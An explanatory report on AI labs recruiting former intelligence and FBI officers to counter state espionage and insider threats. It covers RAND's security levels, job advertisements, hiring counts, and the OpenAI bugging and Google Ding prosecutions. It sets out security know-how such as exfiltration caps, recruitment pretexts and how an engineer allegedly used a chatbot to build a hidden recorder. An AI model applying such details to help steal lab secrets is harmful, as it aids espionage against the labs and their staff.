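# Former Intelligence and FBI Officers in AI Company Security: Counterintelligence, Insider Risk and the Effects on Staff

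## What do these security jobs protect, and from whom?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them now recruit intelligence veterans, meaning people who once worked for an agency such as the CIA or the NSA, for the FBI, or for a military security or counterintelligence service. They are hired to keep foreign governments from getting the company's models and research, and to notice when someone inside the company is helping such a government. Constantin (2026) reported on the trend in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* and quoted the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

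Counterintelligence is work to detect and defeat the activities of foreign intelligence services. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation, including employees, contractors and suppliers. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm deliberately, carelessly or under pressure from someone else. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). In October, an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI prompted researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026).

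### What a lab has worth stealing

The most obvious target is the model itself. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run it. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. A thief avoids that expense, and can also remove the safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and distribute an unrestricted version.

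A lab's algorithmic secrets are its unpublished methods for training and running models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly equivalent to tripling the hardware each year. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, which soon becomes outdated, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief builds. Using the method requires chips, data and engineers, so rival labs and governments with their own AI industries have the most to gain from stealing it.

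Spies would also want other information that labs hold, such as product and chip-purchasing plans, and the documents and questions that customers send to the models. Some labs hold discoveries with direct intelligence value. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). A foreign service that stole such findings could in theory read large amounts of encrypted Western data.

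Weights and methods need different defences, chiefly because they differ in size. The weights of a frontier model can fill a terabyte or more, and few people need to read the file directly, since staff can query or adjust the model through software that never releases the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, proposes that labs cap the flow of data out of the machines that hold the weights, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leak. Compressed or partial copies may work well enough, so the report advises labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, which would take about 28 years.

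Such a cap doesn't protect ideas. Some of the most valuable methods take only a few sentences to explain, and experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on said one could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Engineers need the methods to do their jobs, so copies accumulate in code, slides, chat messages and people's memories. The main defence is to limit who learns what, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their recommendations around compartments, which are bodies of information open only to a named list of people who need them. Compartments change whom researchers may talk to, while locking up files is only somewhat inconvenient for them.

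Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities without breaking into the lab. In a method called distillation, they ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA say that companies in China do this to American models, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Vetting staff doesn't prevent distillation, because it doesn't require an insider.

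### Four kinds of security work

People often use the word "security" for four different jobs. Suppose a researcher's account copies several hundred internal documents at two in the morning. Information security staff would first want to know whether the researcher did it or an outsider had taken over the account. They look for weaknesses and intrusions in computer systems, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and unusual traffic. Physical and corporate security staff would check who was in the building. They manage guards, badges and searches, and look for intruders, hidden devices and threats to employees.

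If the researcher did copy the files, insider-risk investigators take over the case, because they deal with people who have authorized access. They ask whether the copying fits the person's work, whether it followed a dispute or resignation, and whether it has an innocent explanation.

Counterintelligence officers start from the other end, with the foreign service. They try to learn what it wants, which employees it would approach and under what pretext, and whether several odd events belong to one operation. A common method, as RAND describes it, is for someone with a false identity to offer an employee an attractive business or academic relationship, often at a conference or online. Firms such as OpenAI now train staff to recognise "honeypots", approaches through romance or sex, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). (To an information security engineer a honeypot is a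 decoy system. RAND suggests one that holds a fake copy of the weights.)

The distinction matters for recruitment because an engineer who defended government networks may never have interviewed a suspect, and a former FBI agent may never have secured a data centre.

### Kinds of insider

Motive matters to an investigator because the warning signs and remedies depend on it. Careless insiders mean no harm, but they may plug in a USB stick they found in the car park or talk too freely over dinner. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people without malice. For these people, training and well-designed systems do more good than investigation.

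Disgruntled insiders want revenge, and colleagues may notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Commercially motivated insiders take files or know-how to sell, to found a company or to impress a new employer, so a resignation is the time to watch for theft.

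Ideological insiders act for a cause. One of RAND's examples is Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. The Cubans recruited her through her opposition to American policy in Central America. In an AI lab, the cause might be openness or slower AI development. Many loyal employees hold those views too, so an investigator can learn very little from the views alone.

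A state-compromised insider works for a government. The government may have recruited the person with money or persuasion, trained them before they applied for the job, or used threats. The threats can target family and friends, so even an employee who has no grievance and isn't greedy can be compromised.

The motives overlap, and a skilled intelligence service exploits this. RAND stresses that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They can also fit the story to the target. They might tell an employee who finds the company too secretive that the goal is transparency, or tell one who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the goal is to slow it down. Such an employee may sincerely believe in the cause and have no idea that a state is involved. An investigator who looks only at the employee will conclude that the motive was ideological, and it takes counterintelligence to find the government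 behind the recruitment.

### RAND's five levels

Labs and their critics take much of their vocabulary for these threats from the 2024 RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff of AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights. It sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind an operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

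| Level | Attackers | Rough limit of the operation | Main personnel measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Regular compulsory training; mock phishing attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Insider-threat programme; background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access |
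| 4 | Leading state hackers and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Stricter insider-threat programme; monitoring of people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material |

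RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in one category because it judged that stopping either would require a similar investment. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL4 the opponent is a state, and the recommendations begin to resemble government practice. RAND recommends screening people with direct access to the weights, modeled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to screen people who work with nuclear weapons. It also recommends that labs get support from counterintelligence agencies where they can, and that employees know how to report suspected illegitimate access, if necessary to the FBI when a senior colleague is involved. RAND recommends vetting investors too, since a foreign government could apply pressure through them.

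At SL3, RAND also wants the security team to include at least one person with hands-on experience of capable state hackers. At SL4, it wants at least ten such people in a team of about 100, with experience of attack as well as defence. People learn how states attack mainly in government, which partly explains why labs recruit there. At SL5, RAND wants protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret compartmented information. In 2024 it judged that level out of reach and thought labs would probably need help from the national security community to attain it.

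All of this is based on expert judgement, and RAND presents the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

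### What has followed, and where the labs stand

Other organisations have since used the scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose planned security measures follow RAND's recommendations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements. It cites US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets and for equipment that gives off stray signals.

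Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the levels to algorithmic secrets, where the demands on staff are much greater. Level 3 includes screening of new hires, spot checks, and software that flags unusual user behaviour. Level 4 adds a duty to report relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications, and searches on leaving secure rooms. It also adds compulsory holidays, because irregularities tend to surface while the person responsible is away. At level 5, only people with a security clearance (a government decision that a person may see classified information) or an equivalent check could work on certain methods. They could not do so from home, and the listed measures include on-site living quarters.

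Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts from both ordinary cybersecurity and intelligence. Some of the cybersecurity experts doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most of the intelligence experts considered them essential for defending against states. A lab that hires intelligence veterans may therefore end up with different defences from one that promotes its own engineers.

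There is little public evidence of which RAND security level labs have reached. Lisa Thiergart said in an undated talk, *Security*, that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its own "ASL-3" standard, which is separate from RAND's scale, with security measures aimed at non-state attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varied across the industry and might not withstand sophisticated attackers, though it identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

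On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that neither was "even fully" at that level, according to Faisal. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

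That objection casts doubt on the exact grade but not on the broader finding. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic itself described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer does better. RAND's protections against insiders also begin at SL3. If the reviews are right, two of the leading labs cannot yet count on stopping a determined employee who acts alone, and one with a government's help would be even harder to stop.

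## Who has been hired, and into which roles?

Only a handful of these recruits are publicly named, and their powers differ greatly. A head of corporate security can open an investigation into an employee. A board member can question the head of security about it afterwards, and an outside adviser can only give an opinion. Almost all the investigators who would interview a suspected insider are anonymous. The evidence about them consists of one data company's count and the labs' job advertisements.

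### People who run security day to day

Constantin reported that Aristedes Mahairas joined OpenAI in August 2025 as global head of corporate security, after nearly 24 years at the FBI. His job probably includes overseeing investigations of OpenAI's own staff as well as protecting people and buildings, since the company's early 2024 job advertisement, *Insider Risk Investigator*, placed both under corporate security.

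OpenAI was recruiting former FBI agents well before Mahairas arrived. Three examples appear in The Org, a public directory of company staff. A vice-president of corporate security who came in 2023 had joined the FBI in 1988 and served for more than 20 years as a supervisory special agent. A senior manager who started in July 2023 had been a special agent from 2002 to 2022, and a director of corporate security had been an FBI supervisor and a New York state trooper. Such entries go out of date, so they are better evidence of who joined than of who is still there.

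An FBI background is only a rough guide to what these people can do. Only the senior manager's profile mentions national security intelligence, and he also served on a SWAT team. The vice-president left the Bureau around 2011 and then worked in security at LinkedIn, Lending Club and Twitter for about twelve years. The director and OpenAI's international security lead had also worked at Twitter. According to The Org, the international security lead spent thirty years in law enforcement, including time at Interpol for the Irish police. What looks like recruitment from law enforcement may partly be former members of Twitter's security team reuniting at a new employer.

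The reported CIA recruits are harder to assess. On 24 November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had taken people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. According to Constantin, the newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. The recruits' names, number and previous jobs are not public. The previous jobs matter most, because some CIA employees recruit foreign agents, some analyse reports and others investigate the agency's own staff. Someone who used to recruit agents would know how an attempt to recruit an engineer might unfold, while a former analyst might know more about Chinese industrial policy.

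OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from industry to defend its computer systems as chief information security officer. He had spent more than ten years at the data-analytics company Palantir, over six of them in the same role, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*.

### Directors and advisers

The best known of the former officials is Paul Nakasone, a retired general. President Trump picked him in 2018 to lead both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-warfare organisation, and he held both posts until he retired in February 2024, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune (2024). That June, OpenAI (2024) announced that he had joined its board and would sit on its Safety and Security Committee. The board can dismiss the chief executive, as an earlier one did with Sam Altman, although he soon returned. But a director learns about security mainly from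 papers and briefings, and doesn't decide which alerts to follow up or whom to interview.

Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and former senator Roy Blunt. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Dave Luber, a former NSA director of cybersecurity, also joined. An advisory council has no authority over staff, and the company can ignore its advice.

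Companies may also want such people for reasons that have little to do with spies. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026), an article on the "rush" for intelligence veterans, says companies recruit former agency chiefs because they hope to win public contracts and reassure the administration. That explanation fits well-connected senior figures better than it fits investigators. It is also hard to test from outside, because a former NSA director can help a company with both security and sales.

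OpenAI has government secrets to protect. Its job advert *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes an industrial security team that supports the company's "classified and national security work". Another, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, is for someone to build secure facilities and run the personnel programmes that the government requires. People in these jobs protect government information on company premises, under rules familiar from defence contracting. They may never handle a case about model weights, but their CVs would look much like those of people hired to catch spies.

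### Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Meta's publicly known security recruits of 2026 are researchers. In June, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) described an internal memo about hires from Virtue AI, a firm that makes tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them and for limiting what the systems do in use. Two of the senior recruits report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta's Superintelligence Lab, and a third reports to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. According to the memo, the aim is to keep products and AI agents safe and reliable, which is a different task from detecting when a foreign intelligence service approaches an employee.

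xAI has advertised for people who detect and respond to computer intrusions. Next to OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026), one job board listed an xAI analyst post at $140,000 to $180,000 and an engineering post at $200,000 to $340,000.

xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not appear to have any publicly known former intelligence officers in roles like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that they have none, because Google and Microsoft have large security departments and companies seldom announce appointments below the most senior level. OpenAI, for example, has not named its reported CIA recruits.

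### How far to trust the Revelio figures

The only numbers come from Revelio Labs, which tracks companies' workforces using public data such as online profiles and job postings. Reuters compiled its figures on counterintelligence roles and published them on 12 November 2026.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not reported | 9 | 22 |
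| Nvidia | not reported | not reported | 16 |

Anthropic's figure rose by 56 per cent in 2025 and by 136 per cent in 2026, with several weeks of the year still to go. OpenAI's rose by 144 per cent. (Nvidia makes AI chips and isn't a frontier lab in the sense used here.)

Secondary accounts disagree about what Revelio counted. Ma writes that Anthropic "has hired 33 employees for counterintelligence functions". *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026; roughly, "Silicon Valley giants urgently seek mole-hunters on million-yuan salaries"), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, uses a word that can mean either hiring or advertising for staff. Counts of hires and advertisements could differ greatly. OpenAI had posted its advertisement for a senior investigator by July 2025, and it later appeared on several other job boards, so a careless count of postings could include that one vacancy several times.

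Ma is probably right that the figures count people who joined, though neither account settles the matter. His wording is specific, and he also writes that Nvidia "hired 16 people". Huxiu is less reliable on details that readers can check. Its summary dates Anthropic's figure of nine to 2023, while the body of the article dates it to 2024. It also wrongly states that OpenAI's senior investigator must already hold a security clearance.

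It is also unclear how Revelio classifies jobs as "counterintelligence", since neither Ma nor Huxiu explains its method. Revelio might require the word in a job title, or accept it in a list of skills. One of the vacancies that Reuters cited alongside the counts was for an Anthropic engineer who tracks hackers and writes software. If Revelio includes such posts, some of the 33 are programmers who study malware.

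The published figures also don't show how many of those hired are intelligence veterans. Someone hired for a counterintelligence job may have come from corporate investigations, and this count would miss a former CIA officer who joined a sales or policy team. Fortune's figures therefore don't fully support its headline about "former spooks".

The growth also needs to be compared with overall hiring. If Anthropic hired about 2.4 times as many people of every kind in 2026 as in 2025, the share going into counterintelligence did not change. Neither Ma nor Huxiu gives total hiring. The job site Simplify's copies of two listings, OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* and Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, put each company at between 1,001 and 5,000 employees around the start of 2025. On those figures, Anthropic's 14 hires in 2025 were between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent of its staff, a range too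 wide to show a trend.

Even so, the counts and dates show that the scandals reported in autumn 2026 did not set off the hiring. Nearly all of Nvidia's 16 recruits must have joined before the reported scandal there in early November. OpenAI was looking for a senior investigator more than a year before the alleged bugging of its offices.

### Four job advertisements

The job advertisements show the work more clearly. OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator in 2024 and a senior global security investigator in 2026, and the two advertisements show how its requirements changed. Anthropic advertised separately for an insider risk investigator, who watches the company's own people, and a security engineer in threat intelligence, who watches its attackers.

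| Post | Experience | Security clearance | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, insider risk investigator, 2024 | 3 years or more | Not mentioned | $225,000–275,000 |
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator, 2026 | 8 years or more | Held, or willing and eligible to obtain one | $230,400–500,000 |
| Anthropic, insider risk investigator, 2026 | 5–8 years, and 3–5 years of investigative interviewing | Not mentioned | $245,000–305,000 |
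| Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer, 2026 | 5 years or more | Not mentioned | $320,000–405,000 |

OpenAI was advertising the 2024 post by May of that year, and introduced it with the words "As a part of our commitment to the White House". This presumably refers to the voluntary pledges that OpenAI and other developers made in July 2023, which included safeguards against insider threats. The job would be familiar to any experienced corporate investigator. The investigator would combine data from several sources to find suspicious activity, work with the legal and personnel departments, train staff and oversee tools that stop data leaving the company.

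A companion post, OpenAI's *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, also from 2024, was closer to intelligence work. OpenAI asked for an understanding of foreign intelligence services and familiarity with counterintelligence methods. The investigator would search "open source" information, which anyone can find, such as social media posts and public records, for signs that foreign governments were involved in theft. They would also run checks on individuals and organisations. Although OpenAI asked for only three years' experience, it was thinking about foreign spies from early on.

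OpenAI's senior investigator role of 2026 involves cases that last for months and may concern an employee, an outsider or a supplier. The investigator is expected to combine computer logs, door records, forensic examination of devices and interviews, and to contact law enforcement when necessary. The duties also include examining the hardware and software supply chain, including the possibility that equipment arrives already compromised. Applicants need "deep specialization in geopolitical threat domains" and must be able to write complex database queries unaided.

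OpenAI has raised its experience requirements for insider risk investigators, but by less than Huxiu's comparison suggests. Huxiu takes the change from three years' experience to eight as a sign that ordinary investigators no longer suffice. The comparison is partly unfair because only one of the two jobs is senior. Following one job title over time is a better test, and OpenAI already required at least five years in the version of the insider risk post it ran around the turn of 2025. In an advertisement for "secure manufacturing and stealth environments", it has since sought a specialist with at least eight years' experience to investigate leaks and insider activity around unreleased hardware.

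Anthropic's post changed more in its duties than in its seniority. In 2025, Anthropic wanted its *Insider Risk Investigator* to be an expert in technical investigations and hardware forensics who would protect intellectual property and trade secrets. By 2026, it had added "Technical & Human Intelligence" to the title, and the list of things to protect began with "our people". The investigator now interviews employees about sensitive matters and watches for outsiders who target them. The job still involves many hours of work on alerts and logs, and the company expects its investigators to use its own model, Claude, for that work.

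The threat-intelligence engineer tracks hacking groups that might attack an AI lab, takes apart their malware and uses the findings to write rules that raise an alarm when the same methods appear on Anthropic's systems. The engineer also searches those systems for intruders that existing alarms have missed, and exchanges information with other companies and with government. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a similar job that also involves looking for people who misuse OpenAI's models.

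### Which of these skills come from government?

People gain experience of investigating foreign intelligence services mainly in government. The FBI leads such investigations inside the United States, and its agents can use court-approved surveillance and classified reports that no company has. Investigators who have worked on many cases learn to recognise the early stages of recruitment. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, lists four signs: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. A company that has a real case once in several years can't give its staff much practice at recognising these signs.

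A security clearance also comes from government, though a company with classified contracts can sponsor an employee for one, which is presumably why OpenAI accepts applicants who are willing and eligible to get one. The condition still narrows the field, because only US citizens can hold clearances, with rare exceptions. A clearance may also help in the job, since a cleared investigator could receive a classified warning about an employee that the FBI could not share with anyone else at the company. Anthropic doesn't ask for a clearance in either of its two advertisements, though it counted a Top Secret clearance as an advantage for another threat-intelligence post. It also says in its insider risk advertisement that it sponsors visas, though not for every role.

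People can learn the remaining skills in several places. Police officers and fraud investigators learn to conduct interviews. Private security firms have studied state hackers for years, and Anthropic asks its engineer for deep knowledge of particular groups, wherever the applicant acquired it. Engineers learn to write production software and defend cloud systems mostly in industry. For a post in insider-threat detection, OpenAI asks for broad technical knowledge and five years in intrusion detection or insider risk, with no preference for a government career.

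Anthropic's insider risk job posting lists government experience as optional, along with experience at a technology company. A later version, *Insider Risk Investigator* from the summer of 2026, also requires at least one or two years in the private sector, so someone who went straight from the FBI to Anthropic would not qualify. Anthropic doesn't explain the addition, but one likely reason is that a private investigator has to work within employment law and alongside a personnel department, without an agent's legal powers.

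These advertisements appeared on sites with different audiences, which suggests a mixed pool of applicants. In May, a careers site for public-sector workers listed OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) under "Public Safety". Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* appeared on a jobs board for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about the dangers of AI. But job boards often copy advertisements automatically, so neither company necessarily chose these audiences.

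### Pay and the shortage of candidates

According to Revelio, most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The half-million dollars in the headlines is the top of OpenAI's range for its senior investigator. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* gives a range for San Francisco that starts at $383,000. OpenAI also offers shares, which in a fast-growing company may be worth more than the difference between two salaries. Huxiu puts the total pay of top corporate security chiefs at $1 million to $4 million including shares, but its range for OpenAI's 2024 investigator starts $85,000 below the advertised one.

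Labs pay former agents well, but in this group of jobs at Anthropic, software skills earn more than skill with people, whether or not the employee has worked for an agency. The insider risk investigator's maximum salary of $305,000 is below the threat-intelligence engineer's minimum of $320,000. In another advertisement, Anthropic offers $300,000 to $405,000 for an ordinary security engineer who detects and responds to intrusions.

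Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs the security firm Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that "Demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience." He is well placed to know, though his firm may also benefit from a shortage. Rising pay at Anthropic is some evidence for his claim. The company raised both ends of its insider risk salary range by about 11 per cent between early 2025 and 2026, from $220,000–275,000 to $245,000–305,000. It accepts applications without a deadline, and in the later advertisement it tells candidates that they don't need every listed skill or any previous experience in AI.

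Other evidence suggests that the companies can fill these posts. Employers who can't find candidates usually relax their requirements, but OpenAI raised its minimum experience and Anthropic began to require private-sector work. An advertisement that stays up for a year may mean that nobody suitable has applied, or that the company keeps hiring for the same role.

The number of hires is also small. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together account for 71 of the 2026 hires in Revelio's data, while the FBI alone has more than 10,000 special agents. If the labs are struggling to recruit, a lack of former agents is unlikely to be the whole reason. The labs want people who can question a colleague tactfully and search millions of log entries, and few careers in government or industry teach both skills.

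## What spying on AI companies has been shown?

Only a few cases of spying on AI companies are public, and most of them involve no proven link to a foreign state, although former officials often describe foreign spying on these companies as routine. Most of the public detail comes from two federal prosecutions in San Francisco. In one, an OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial on charges of bugging a meeting room. In the other, a jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage, and the judge later threw out the espionage verdicts.

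Of these charges, only economic espionage requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant intended or knew that stealing trade secrets would benefit a foreign government. It carries up to fifteen years in prison per count. Theft of trade secrets, which means taking valuable confidential information for the benefit of someone other than its owner, carries up to ten years per count. Secretly recording a private conversation carries up to five years. A conviction for theft or secret recording may therefore not show whether a government was involved.

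### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government.

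The room had no camera, so OpenAI checked footage from elsewhere in the building. The footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined in July 2025, near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI also used its own AI models to study the device and work out where it came from, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company informed the FBI and put a camera in the room.

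The FBI says the new camera recorded Alfozan coming in on 5 October and checking behind the television. He also left a bag in another room that day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog post summarising the government's account. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

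Prosecutors also cite evidence of preparation, saying that Alfozan repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The FBI says he used his wife's chatbot account to get help with the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The alleged questions covered continuous recording, live listening, recording triggered by speech, and encryption of the memory card (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

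Those questions suggest that the recorder's owner built it with a chatbot's help, although OpenAI called the device "sophisticated". An intelligence service would more likely have supplied a finished device and told its agent to keep his identification away from it. These signs are only weak evidence that he acted alone, because a government can recruit an amateur, and a home-made bug is harder to trace back to it.

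Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. On 13 October OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, which are what a hidden microphone would pick up.

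Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI thinks the device behind the television was installed on about 28 September, so recordings from the whole month would mean that he had started earlier or had another way to record.

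### Was the engineer working for Saudi Arabia?

Senior officials treated the arrest as a national security matter from the start. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the Bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the Justice Department section that prosecutes spies is helping with the case. But by mid-October prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with espionage, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). He still faced no espionage charge in mid-November.

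Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia are extensive, and some were public. In a podcast interview in September, he said that he and other Saudis in Silicon Valley had formed a group to advise Saudi organisations, including the kingdom's social insurance agency. He is also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm. Prosecutors made more serious allegations at a detention hearing on 19 October. They said that throughout 2025 and 2026 he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unidentified member of the royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a forthcoming Saudi AI project. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that in May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

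Prosecutors also said that Alfozan, his wife and their son had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, booked by the Saudi government. After the arrest, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would hold even at $10 million and said it "seems like a blank check". Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear for trial and kept him in custody, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

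If these allegations are true, powerful Saudis wanted Alfozan back and were willing to pay for it, but that does not establish that anyone asked him to record his employer. An employer may well pay for a recruit's flight, and Saudi officials have paid bail for students accused of ordinary crimes in the United States, as The Oregonian documented around 2019. An unnamed Middle East expert told the Washington Post that the Saudi government was almost certainly involved, because nobody would do such a thing without being paid. But an engineer about to start a senior job on a rival project might record his old employer's executives to help him do well in the new job.

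On 24 November Judge Tse changed his mind about bail and approved Alfozan's release with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said. "The government doesn't have that." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. Their claim about the audio files does not necessarily contradict the defence, since a recording can contain a trade secret without showing who was meant to hear it.

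The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His lawyer says he has followed every condition of his release (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

The trial begins on 20 January 2027. District Judge Vince Chhabria set the date at the defence's request and said he was worried that Alfozan's lawyers were not receiving all the evidence they should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On the present charge, prosecutors need to prove the recording but not the motive, so even a conviction might leave the motive unknown.

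### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Chhabria also tried the Google case, which has gone much further. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's specialised AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. As far as the charges show, he took no model weights, but the material would help someone build the machines that train models.

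Around June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He did not tell Google about either company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

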